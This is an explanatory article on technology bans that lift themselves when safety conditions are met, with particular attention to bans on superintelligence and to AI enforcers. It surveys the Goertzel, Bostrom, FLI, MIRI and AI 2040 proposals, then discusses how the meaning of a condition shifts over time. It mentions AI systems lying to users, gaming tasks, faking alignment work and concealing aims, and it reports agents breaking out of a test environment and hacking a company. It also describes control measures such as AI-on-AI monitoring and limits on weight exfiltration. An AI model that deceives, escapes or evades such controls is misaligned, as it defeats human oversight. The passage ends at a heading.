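# Relaxing AI-enforced technology bans when verifiable safety conditions are met

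## What a ban that lifts itself consists of

A conditional technology ban forbids a kind of technical work until a stated condition is met, then ends or loosens. In debates about artificial intelligence, the usual target is superintelligence, which means AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, and people who want a ban fear that humans could not control it or undo what it did. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the development will be safe and the public strongly supports going ahead.

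Some authors would also have a ban policed by an AI enforcer, an AI system with the power to detect and stop forbidden technological work. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, sketched one that would guard humanity for a limited time and then give up control. The unlock condition is the fact that, once established, ends or loosens the ban.

### Why hand enforcement to an AI

The argument starts from the possibility that a single careless or malicious project might harm everyone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

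Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough for a nuclear explosion. A government that learnt of this could not rely on secrecy, because physicists elsewhere would rediscover the method, or on seizing the materials, because glass and metal are everywhere. Threats of punishment would not deter what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The remaining option is to watch everybody closely enough to intercept an attempt.

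Human police cannot watch a whole planet, so Bostrom's illustration uses AI to help. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing. The AI only sorts the footage, and a human officer reviews anything suspicious and decides on a response. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom argues that the system would have to exist in advance, because warning of a black ball might come only days or hours before the harm. He gives no overall verdict on whether to build it.

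Goertzel would let the AI make the decisions too. He thinks government agencies are too slow, and that a limited guardian is much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably turns out well. The second claim seems the weakest part of his case, because a guardian with power over every laboratory on Earth would itself need very dependable goals, and Goertzel concedes that he has no perfect way to specify them.

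Among people who work on AI risk, the argument often takes the form of a race. It turns on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Researchers have partial methods for present systems and no agreed method for superintelligence. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) lays out the reasoning in order to reject it:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) could cause human extinction if its makers fail to align it.
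2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

The essay accepts both premises but argues that the conclusion does not follow. It says a developer could show its early results to influential outsiders and let them regulate, and that a company planning to attack its rivals would frighten them into taking more risks. These are good objections to a company appointing itself enforcer, but weaker objections to enforcement by public bodies. The essay supports having some way to destroy hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers do not plan it. Since 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked towards an agreement among major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which need not involve an AI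 enforcer.

### Why a ban with no exit is itself a danger

Bans enforced by humans get evaded and lapse because officials die or lose interest, their successors think differently, and agencies catch only some offenders. An AI enforcer could eliminate all of these accidental ways for a ban to fail.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, explains how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. The power would train an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and give that AGI authority over military and police AIs. It would store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves) in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still upheld the constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's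 military and police AIs complied. A ban on superintelligence enforced like this could remain in place after everyone who had a reason for it was gone.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also raises the possibility that advanced AI would let people make commitments that bind indefinitely. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI agents could make "perfect enforcement" possible for the first time, with a penalty for even the most minor infraction, which could give whoever controls the agents unprecedented legal power. Bostrom worries that a world government could be taken over by a pernicious ideology and then never permit the experiments that would reveal something better.

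Forethought borrows a definition of lock-in from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, under which society locks in a feature at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. Forethought adds that the people in charge of a locked-in society may be able to change it but never do so. A ban can therefore include a procedure for lifting it and still be locked in, if those with the power to lift it don't want to.

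An unlock condition is meant to address both fears. The abstract of a later journal article by Goertzel, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, says the same guardian could hold back the Singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) forever, or only until humanity understands how to bring it about in a positive way. Both versions could use identical surveillance and coercion. They differ in whether the ban ends, so the design of the unlock condition matters a great deal.

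### The five pieces

A ban that lifts itself needs five things, and it can fail at any of them.

- The condition is the fact that has to hold. It may concern the technology (this system will not resist shutdown), human knowledge (scientists agree on how to build it safely) or the surrounding world. Bostrom's account of how a vulnerability ends belongs to the last kind: the danger passes when protective technology makes it affordable to stop a weapon from causing unacceptable damage. He also allows that for some technologies no protection may be possible. A ban with that condition would be permanent in practice, whatever its text promised.
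- The evidence is whatever people offer to show that the condition holds, such as test results, proofs or accident records. Developers in other hazardous industries often assemble it into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case spells out which claim each piece of evidence supports, so a critic can attack a particular link.
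- The judge decides whether the evidence establishes the condition. It may be a person, an institution or an AI, possibly the AI enforcer itself. A judge that is a computer program has no direct view of the outside world and depends on what others feed it, a difficulty that designers of self-executing contracts call the oracle problem.
- The action is what changes once the judge has decided.
- The way back is the procedure for re-imposition, that is, for putting a lifted ban back in force. It needs a trigger and someone with the power to pull it. It also needs a technology that people can still withdraw, and Bostrom's point that nobody can un-invent anything suggests how hard that may be.

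Mistakes about the enforcer raise a similar problem. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to an imagined critic who asks what happens if someone spots a fatal flaw in his AI Nanny shortly after its launch, when nobody can undo it.

### A sample clause

The following clause is invented for illustration. It comes from no treaty, law or proposal.

> Training runs above 10^24 FLOP become permitted when (a) an interpretability audit finds at least 95 of 100 planted defects, (b) a machine-checked proof shows that the system meets a stated safety specification, and (c) five years of operation below the threshold have passed without a serious incident.

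Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training run of 10^24 FLOP uses a million billion billion operations. Rule-makers favor compute as a measure because they can estimate it before the model exists, from the number of chips and the running time, but it only loosely tracks what the model can do.

Interpretability methods examine a neural network's internals to find out what it computes. They are needed because training sets the network's weights automatically, and no programmer writes down the resulting rules. In the audit described in the clause, one team would plant known faults in a model and another would try to find them.

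Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. A computer checks each step of the proof. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, the system will not violate the specification, but the proof gives no assurance about anything the specification leaves out.

Of the five pieces, the clause is missing a judge and a way back. The words "become permitted" make the lifting automatic. Its three requirements are closer to evidence than to the condition itself, because people care whether larger training runs are safe and the requirements are measurable stand-ins for that. The phrase "the system" is also ambiguous. If it means a model above the threshold, nobody may train that model until the ban lifts, so there is nothing yet to prove a theorem about. If it means a smaller model,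 somebody has to argue that the result carries over to a larger one. The clause also depends heavily on what counts as a "serious incident".

### Choices about how the ban ends

With automatic lifting, the ban ends once the judge finds that the conditions are met, and nobody has to make a further decision. The alternative is to have officials review the same evidence, guided by criteria, with the discretion to refuse. Automatic lifting protects developers from officials who would stall indefinitely, which partly addresses the fear of lock-in. But it also removes the person who might notice a problem that the evidence doesn't show. A compromise would lift the ban by default after a waiting period unless a named body objects, though this would give that body a veto.

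A condition also differs from a fixed expiry date. Goertzel gave his guardian a term of 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. Anyone can tell whether 200 years have passed, and a developer can't make the date come sooner. But the date has no connection with safety. Goertzel accepts that if researchers learnt to build a safe superintelligence in year 20, people would have to wait another 180 years. If nobody had solved the problem by year 200, he suggests launching the guardian again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. A condition can follow the state of knowledge, but people can dispute whether it has been met and possibly fake the evidence. The sample clause combines the two approaches, since its five-year record is partly a waiting period.

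Finally, a ban can lift all at once or loosen in steps. For example, the clause could raise the limit from 10^24 FLOP to 3 × 10^24, require a period of observation, and then raise it again. Each step would yield evidence about somewhat larger systems and limit the damage from a mistake. This works if danger grows gradually with scale, but if a dangerous ability appears suddenly between steps, the earlier observations may give no warning.

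### Two ways to be wrong

False lifting means lifting a ban although the technology is not safe. Needless delay means keeping a ban although the technology has become safe. A simple expression for the expected loss shows how they pull against each other:

Expected loss = P(unsafe) × P(lift | unsafe) × cost of false lifting + P(safe) × P(keep | safe) × cost of delay

P(lift | unsafe) is the probability that the ban lifts when the technology is unsafe, and P(keep | safe) is the probability that the ban stays in place when the technology is safe. A stricter condition lowers the first probability and raises the second.

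The audit in the sample clause, taken without the proof and the five-year record, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that an audit method which finds 97% of planted defects is reliable enough and one which finds 90% is not. If the threshold is 95 defects out of 100, the weak method still passes about 6% of the time by luck, and the good method fails about 8% of the time. If the threshold is 99, the weak method passes only about once in 3,000 attempts, but the good method fails about four times in five. Adding more requirements joined by "and" has the same effect as raising the threshold, because it gives a safe system more chances to fail.

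Better evidence can reduce both errors at the same time. If auditors must find at least 950 of 1,000 planted defects, the probability of each error falls below one in a thousand. This assumes that the auditors find each defect independently of the others and that planted defects resemble real ones. If real defects are harder to find than planted ones, a larger sample makes the judge more confident in a wrong answer.

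How strict the conditions for lifting a ban should be depends on how much harm a mistaken lifting would do and how much a needless delay would do. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. If a mistaken lifting could lead to that and nobody could reverse it, a long needless delay may be justified. Goertzel is relaxed about delay because his guardian would also be working to abolish disease and scarcity, so people would live well while they waited. If the enforcer only enforced bans, each year of needless delay would do more harm, because people would go without cures and comforts that a safe superintelligence might have supplied.

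No AI enforcer exists, so the evidence on how one would lift a ban is indirect. It includes the texts of proposals, theory about how conditions lose their meaning or invite gaming, and experiments in which AI systems judge or are inspected. Self-executing contracts and company safety rules show what happens when an established fact triggers an action. Past moratoria include cases in which people lifted a ban conditionally, and measurements of how technical knowledge spreads bear on whether anyone could reinstate a ban after it was lifted.

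## What published proposals say about ending the ban

### A guardian with a term of office

The AI Nanny that Goertzel sketched in 2011 would be a program somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a huge number of robots. It would act on a list of built-in goals. Several of them affect how its rule ends:

- It must cede control of the world "to a more intelligent AI within 200 years".
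- It must prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its other goals.
- It has strong inhibitions against changing its goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It has a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance.
- It must stay open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that it is misinterpreting its goals.

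Goertzel calls the list highly simplified, so it would be unfair to hold him to its exact wording, but a working design would have to fill some gaps. The list requires the successor to be more intelligent but not to be safe. The word "within" suggests that the 200 years is a deadline, which would let the guardian leave early, but Goertzel treats it as a fixed term when he answers his critics. The list also doesn't rank the goals. If most people opposed the handover in year 200, one goal would require the guardian to leave and another would count against leaving. The guardian would have to choose between them, and humans could advise it but not overrule it.

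In his later journal article, Goertzel describes the alternative of holding the Singularity back only until humanity understands it well enough. The ban would then have no fixed end date, and somebody would have to decide when humanity understood enough.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building such a guardian safely would take most of what it takes to build a friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals reliably stay compatible with human welfare. In his essay, Goertzel answers a stronger complaint, that the guardian would be even harder to build than a friendly AI. He thinks the hardest problem with friendly AI is keeping its goals stable while it radically rewrites itself, and his guardian would not rewrite itself. This answers only part of the objection, because the guardian would still need the right goals from the start, and before it handed over to a far more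 intelligent successor, someone would have to tell whether the successor had them too.

### Consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement does not involve an AI enforcer. It sets two minimum conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but does not require anyone to lift it once both are met.

Neither requirement is specific enough for a judge to apply. Scientists might agree that a safe superintelligence is possible without agreeing that a particular company's project is safe. An AI judge could count survey answers, but only after someone had decided whose opinions matter, what to ask them and how large the majority must be. A short public statement can hardly settle these questions, and it probably attracts more signatures by leaving them out.

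The requirement of public support also goes beyond safety. People could refuse a technology because they did not want to live with it, even if every scientist considered it safe. That seems a legitimate reason to keep a ban, but it means the loss from delay depends on more than whether the technology has become safe.

### A halt run by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, contains a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and developers could carry out smaller runs freely. Inspectors would check compliance mainly by locating AI chips and monitoring their use. The treaty would also restrict research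 that advances AI towards superintelligence.

The halt would last "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges", which the team thinks could take decades. This states the halt's purpose, but a judge would also need to know which challenges are critical and what counts as solving them.

The case Scher and colleagues make for a halt suggests why a list of tests would be hard to write. As evidence that researchers have not solved alignment, they note that people can easily craft inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and that models lie to users and find unintended ways to score well on tasks. A treaty could require developers to fix these problems, but Scher and colleagues expect far harder ones to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. A model that passed every test available today might therefore reveal little about superintelligence.

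They also write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI to human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". They use this to argue against licensing schemes, under which officials would approve AI projects one by one. The same argument applies to lifting the halt, because if nobody understands alignment, nobody can yet competently judge whether researchers have solved it.

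The draft does establish a decision-making body, an Executive Council that governs the agreement and can admit other states. Its first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want the number of parties needed for a change to stay small so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The parties can change the compute thresholds during the negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. If both governments wanted to loosen the limits, they could presumably do so without persuading other countries.

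The limit on training compute might also need to be lowered over time, because better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models each year with the same amount of compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, only slightly above the proposed limit, and a later model trained below the limit could be more capable. If the limit stays the same, the ban gradually loosens without anyone having judged that this is safe.

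### A ceiling that rises in steps

*AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a plan called Plan A. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) outlines the plan's main steps, as explained by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause, with AIs about as capable as the best human experts, and use these AIs to work on alignment. Around 2040, before developing superintelligence, they give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans keep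 running day-to-day policy.

Each permission has a different condition. During the pause, the safety case for running expert-level AIs rests mainly on control, preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Guards protect the data centres, and the network connections are so slow that copying an AI's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything it does, while teams of attackers keep testing the defences. Alexander doesn't think any of this would contain a true superintelligence.

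Before people rely on the AIs' alignment research, they need reason to believe the AIs aren't faking it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, describes this stage in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Researchers would have an interpretability probe that finds no secret plotting and a detailed account of how training produced the AI's honesty. He calls such an AI "non-robustly" aligned because nobody could prove it would stay honest in untested situations.

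Alexander's condition for the handover is that people are very certain the AIs are fully aligned. Building superintelligence would also require an alignment plan that provably works for it.

This is the most detailed exit in any of the proposals, and it has the advantage that people learn from each stage before deciding about the next. They can also refuse the handover. Kokotajlo says that if researchers had not solved the problems by 2040, governments "could have just kept delaying".

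However, Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not waiting too long. The deal might collapse, as arms control agreements have before. A country could hide an estimated 1.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using them might become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Hardware and algorithms would also improve until much smaller data centres could train dangerous models, and other catastrophes could happen in the meantime. Alexander concludes that the work should take decades at most. These reasons apply whether or not the AIs are safe, and officials would feel them most strongly if alignment research went badly and the pause dragged on. In practice, officials may therefore have less freedom to keep delaying than it seems.

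Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could verify what those companies were doing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the countries have no procedure for settling disagreements before they start destroying each other's investments, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It also questions whether decisions based on bargaining power would be wise. The lack of a procedure seems a serious gap, because two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it justifies a higher ceiling.

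*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), notes that flawed safety cases win approval in one of the scenario's alternative branches. In that branch, human institutions wrongly lift the ban even though outsiders can see how companies train their models.

According to Kokotajlo, people at MIRI expect something similar to happen earlier, with decision-makers approving designs that only seem aligned before anyone has built trustworthy expert-level AIs. Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that humans working with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely to be "back off" and that people are unlikely to listen. Soares nevertheless calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development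 down. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A, although that figure includes causes other than mistaken approvals.

### Who would lift the ban

| Proposal | Condition | Judge | Automatic or discretionary | Re-imposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | 200 years pass and a more intelligent AI takes over | The AI enforcer | Automatic | Relaunch if the term ends without a solution; none after a handover |
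| Future of Life Institute statement | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not named | Discretionary | None stated |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Solutions to critical alignment problems | Executive Council, starting with the US and China | Discretionary | The parties can change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Safety cases for higher ceilings; near-certainty about alignment for the handover | National regulators and the two governments | Discretionary | If the deal fails, the parties destroy newer chips, which slows a race but does not restore the ban |

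The proposals have mostly moved away from having machines lift the ban, though four documents are a small sample. In the 2011 proposal, the AI enforcer ends its own rule, while those from 2025 and 2026 leave the first decision to people.

It is less accurate about enforcement. Plan A uses AIs to monitor other AIs, and its last stage closely resembles Goertzel's guardian. Once people have handed over control of the weapons, the AIs advise on when superintelligence is safe, and Astral Codex Ten would follow their advice even if they advised waiting until 2100. An AI would then be both the enforcer and, in effect, the judge of the last unlock condition. The main difference from Goertzel's plan is that people would have spent years examining these AIs before trusting them.

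A ban might need an AI enforcer even if the proposal doesn't include one. AI 2040 also describes a Plan S, a nearly complete halt to AI research for an unspecified period. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, argues that slowing AI progress tenfold in this way would require massive and intrusive surveillance with help from AI. The reviewer suspects that there is only a modest window between AI becoming good enough to enforce such a halt and it being too late for the halt to help.

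### Whether to write the exit in advance

Plan S also raises the question of whether to specify an exit at all. One of the scenario's authors commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the main argument against Plan S, which is that a complete pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and that the risk from secret projects would grow the longer the pause lasted.

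A commenter wanted Plan S to include a programme of human intelligence enhancement. They were inclined to "defer these questions to smarter and wiser future people", except those that affect decisions people have to make now. They compared this to not making an important and irreversible life decision while drunk or tired.

The author replied that he had written Plan S in less detail and left its ending ambiguous. He saw other ways for the world to become better prepared, such as better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors and a shift in the burden of proof. He also worried that enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster. He thought it very unlikely that the whole population's intelligence could be raised by as much as the commenter had in mind, even within 60 years.

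Kokotajlo and the commenter disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. The commenter thought that people might be further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, any test written today would probably measure the wrong things. Kokotajlo thinks that a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs, thinking 100 times faster than humans, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. On that view, it is reasonable to plan the stages now, although he doesn't expect the world to solve alignment in time on its current path.

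The commenter seems right about the technical content of the tests. But people don't need to know how to align a superintelligence to decide who the judge is, who bears the burden of proof and what happens when the judges disagree. Scher and colleagues make some of these decisions by creating the Executive Council. If a ban leaves all of them for later, future officials can easily avoid ever making them.

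Deferring also works much better with human institutions than with an AI enforcer. A later council can rewrite a bad condition, but Goertzel's guardian is strongly inhibited from changing its goals, so people would have to choose a good condition before launch or include the power to revise it among those goals. His mandate to listen to thoughtful humans partly provides this power, but it covers only mistakes in how the guardian interprets its goals, not goals that were wrong from the beginning.

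### Critics who want no ban

Many critics reject the ban regardless of how it would end, and Mowshowitz collected a number of their comments. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds AI 2040 so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between those who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those, like him, who don't. If Lee is right, the ban would do great harm and prevent very little, and changing the conditions for lifting it wouldn't fix that.

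Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos safe. He argues that alignment has improved alongside capabilities and will continue to, because customers want AI they can control. He would not sacrifice property rights or hand power to new institutions without an "extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that Plan A would scale quickly to expert-level AIs and only then pause.

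Tabarrok's market argument is strong for faults that customers notice, but weaker for what Kokotajlo calls hidden failures, in which an AI conceals its aims until it no longer needs to. Nobody can tell which product is safer in that case, so customers can't choose it.

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A aims to avoid authoritarianism, but he calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He says they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' free speech and bar unreasonable searches. Naam favours third-party audits instead. He would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff (a sudden rise in AI capability), a risk of losing control and plausible antisocial intentions in AI.

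Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would satisfy Naam. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo treats this as a real case of lost control. The incident is relevant to the second item in Naam's list and perhaps the third, but it doesn't establish that a fast takeoff is possible.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, says he doesn't know whether AI will remain a normal technology or become superintelligent soon. He suggests that people on both sides of that question agree in advance on triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown or pause if enough of them occur. Both sides could accept this, since sceptics expect the triggers never to occur and people worried about AI expect that they will. Supporters and opponents of a ban could in principle agree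 on a condition for lifting it because they, too, have different expectations about whether it will be met.

Mowshowitz would welcome such a deal but asks who would make it and why anyone should expect the parties to honour it, since people have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation. The same doubt applies to a promise to lift a ban. An AI enforcer could make that promise more credible, because it would not get nervous or lose interest once the condition was met. But an AI that could not break the promise would have to keep it even if people discovered that they had chosen the wrong condition.

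## Theory on whether a condition written today keeps its meaning

A condition for lifting a ban describes the world in the concepts of the people who wrote it. The judge who applies it decades later may have a better theory of the world, which may not include those concepts. This change in basic concepts is called an ontological shift, and it can leave older terms without a clear referent.

When scientific theories change, an old term can have one clear successor, several, or none. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives examples of each in an interview by Filan (2022), *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. "Energy" had one clear successor when relativity replaced Newton's physics. "Temperature" has two, a quantity in physics and the sensation of heat or cold that neuroscientists study. The elements of the ancient Greeks, such as "air" and "fire", have none, because nothing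 in modern physics corresponds to them. A law about energy could therefore still have been applied after the change in theory, while one about temperature would have become ambiguous and one about the element of fire would have become impossible to apply.

### De Blanc's mapping between an old model and a new one

The problem is easiest to see in an artificial agent whose goal refers to a particular model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers specified the temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so it can't work out which states satisfy the goal and has to translate the goal before it can plan.

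De Blanc proposes a way to do this:

1. The programmers write an old model, O₀, with a finite number of states, and a utility function U that gives each state a value.
2. The agent comes to believe that a new model, O₁, is more accurate.
3. It builds a mapping φ from the new states to the old ones. The mapping can be uncertain, so a new state might count as 60% one old state and 40% another.
4. It values each new state s by averaging over the old states t: U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t).

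The difficult step is choosing φ. To do this, De Blanc adds a second mapping, from old states to new ones, and searches for the pair that lets each model best simulate the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should give matching predictions of what the sensors will show. De Blanc measures each mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the sum.

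He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best mapping from ten runs of the search matches the ends with the old ends, the second cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It splits the middle cell almost evenly, 0.503 to the old second cell and 0.496 to the old third.

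The goal keeps its meaning because the longer corridor still has a right end. But de Blanc concedes that someone could argue, at a stretch, that the agent should now stand one step from the end, since the corridor is longer than expected. This goal was also easy to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second cell, the new middle cell would have had about half the value of that cell.

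### Where the mapping is arbitrary

A smaller, invented example has the same structure as a rule about AI. Suppose a rule divides AI systems into two states, "in training" and "in use", and forbids only the first. Operators can move a system forward from training into use, or back again. A better theory adds a middle state, in which the system keeps learning while people use it, so it now takes two moves forward to get from training into use. A monitor reports "training" and "use" correctly in those two states, but in the middle state it reports each half the time.

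Let p be the probability with which φ counts the middle state as training. If use has a value of 1 and training a value of 0, the middle state is worth 1 − p. De Blanc's criterion can't favour use or training, because each model is its own mirror image. A mapping with p = 0.7 would score the same as the reversed mapping with p = 0.3, so either p = 0.5 scores best or mirrored mappings tie for best. An agent that weighs outcomes against each other can work with a value of 0.5, but a judge has to say whether the system is forbidden, so somebody must choose a cut-off.

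Suppose engineers replace the monitor with one that reads "training" 80% of the time in the middle state. Because the criterion rewards agreement about sensor readings, p rises above 0.5 and the middle state tips towards the forbidden side, even though the system is no more dangerous than before.

This happens because de Blanc wants the mapping to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what the states are called. That is reasonable for a general method, but people forbid training for a reason, and that reason isn't in the list of states, actions and readings. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes infeasible for large ones.

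### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a related problem in 1945, when he introduced the idea of open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the facts nor the word's established use settles whether it applies. Waismann imagined a creature next door that looks and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The established use of the word "cat" doesn't determine whether this creature is one. According to a passage Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann thought that most, but not all, empirical concepts have open texture.

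Open texture differs from vagueness. People can fix the vagueness of "tall" by agreeing on a height, but they can't fix open texture in advance because they don't know where the gap will appear. The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example is the word "mother", which seemed clear until technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it.

A common reply is that some words refer to natural kinds, such as gold or water. On this view, associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" means whatever shares the underlying nature of the stuff people have been calling gold, and scientists discover that nature. A better theory would then make a rule about gold easier to apply. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics but ask how anyone can tell which words are supposed to name natural kinds. "Neural network" might name one, but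 "serious incident" surely doesn't, because its boundaries depend on what people want to prevent.

H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park has a core of plain cases, such as an ordinary car, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, such as a toy car. The words alone don't decide a case in the penumbra, so the judge has to choose, usually by considering the rule's purpose. Automatic lifting of a ban is meant to follow from a finding of fact, but an AI judge that meets a case in the penumbra has to exercise discretion that perhaps nobody intended to give it.

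### What happens to the sample clause

The sample clause permits training runs above 10^24 FLOP after an audit, a proof and five years without a serious incident. Its drafters would be thinking of present methods, in which a company trains a neural network for some months and then releases it.

A "training run" in this sense has a beginning and an end. Suppose a system instead learns continuously, using 10^21 FLOP a day. If regulators add up all the compute since its first day, it crosses the threshold after 1,000 days. If they treat each day as a separate run, it never crosses the threshold. If 1,000 copies share what they learn and regulators count them together, they cross it on the first day. All three methods give the same result for a conventional training run, so past practice can't settle which is right.

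The audit is designed to find "defects" in a neural network. A system made of ordinary programs that it constantly rewrites has no weights to tamper with. Auditors could plant bugs in the programs, but nobody would know whether finding 95 out of 100 bugs was as reassuring as finding 95 out of 100 faults in a network. A dangerous fault might also arise from the way thousands of copies interact, even if no single copy is defective.

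A "serious incident" sounds like an event that happens on a particular date and is someone's fault. If AI systems gradually took over decisions from elected officials, people might lose a great deal without any such event.

When a term stops referring to anything, the effect on the ban depends on the term's role in the clause. If "training run" no longer refers to anything, the ban covers nothing, and developers can go ahead without meeting any condition. If "planted defect" no longer does, nobody can pass the audit, and the ban becomes permanent. If "serious incident" no longer does, the five-year requirement is met automatically. An ontological shift can therefore lift the ban wrongly or prolong it needlessly, and the same clause can be open to both risks.

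Lawyers already face a commercial version of this problem. Agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft tied some of the companies' rights to the arrival of AGI, a term with many competing definitions.

### Defining terms by what they do

One remedy is to avoid naming a mechanism. The clause could say "any process that makes an AI system more capable" instead of "training run". That wording covers continuous learning and systems that aren't neural networks.

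The most durable condition would refer only to sensor readings. De Blanc points out that the readings an agent can receive stay the same when its theory changes, so a goal about readings never needs translating. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has a goal of this kind, since it tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc rejects the approach because people care about the world outside the agent. Readings are only a proxy for that world, and the agent may learn to manipulate them. A clause that lifted the ban after five years of normal readings would remain clear, but normal readings might no longer be evidence of safety.

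Definitions closer to what people care about introduce new words with open texture. For example, it is unclear whether a system becomes "more capable" when someone gives it a better search engine. Functions that used to go together can also separate, as they did with "mother". A process might make a system better at chemistry but worse at planning.

Stating the rule's purpose beside the definition would help. Shapiro and Roberts note that classification depends on what people are doing. A cook, for example, groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. If the clause explained that the limit exists to stop anyone creating a system too powerful to control, a judge would have good reason to add up the compute from all 1,000 days. But the judge would then have to interpret the rule's purpose, which gives up much of the certainty that made automatic lifting attractive.

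It probably also helps to write conditions about plain outcomes, since a condition like "no one has died" is likely to keep its meaning longer than "no defect remains". Armstrong remarks that although the Greek elements have no modern successors, the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink has survived.

### Pointing to examples

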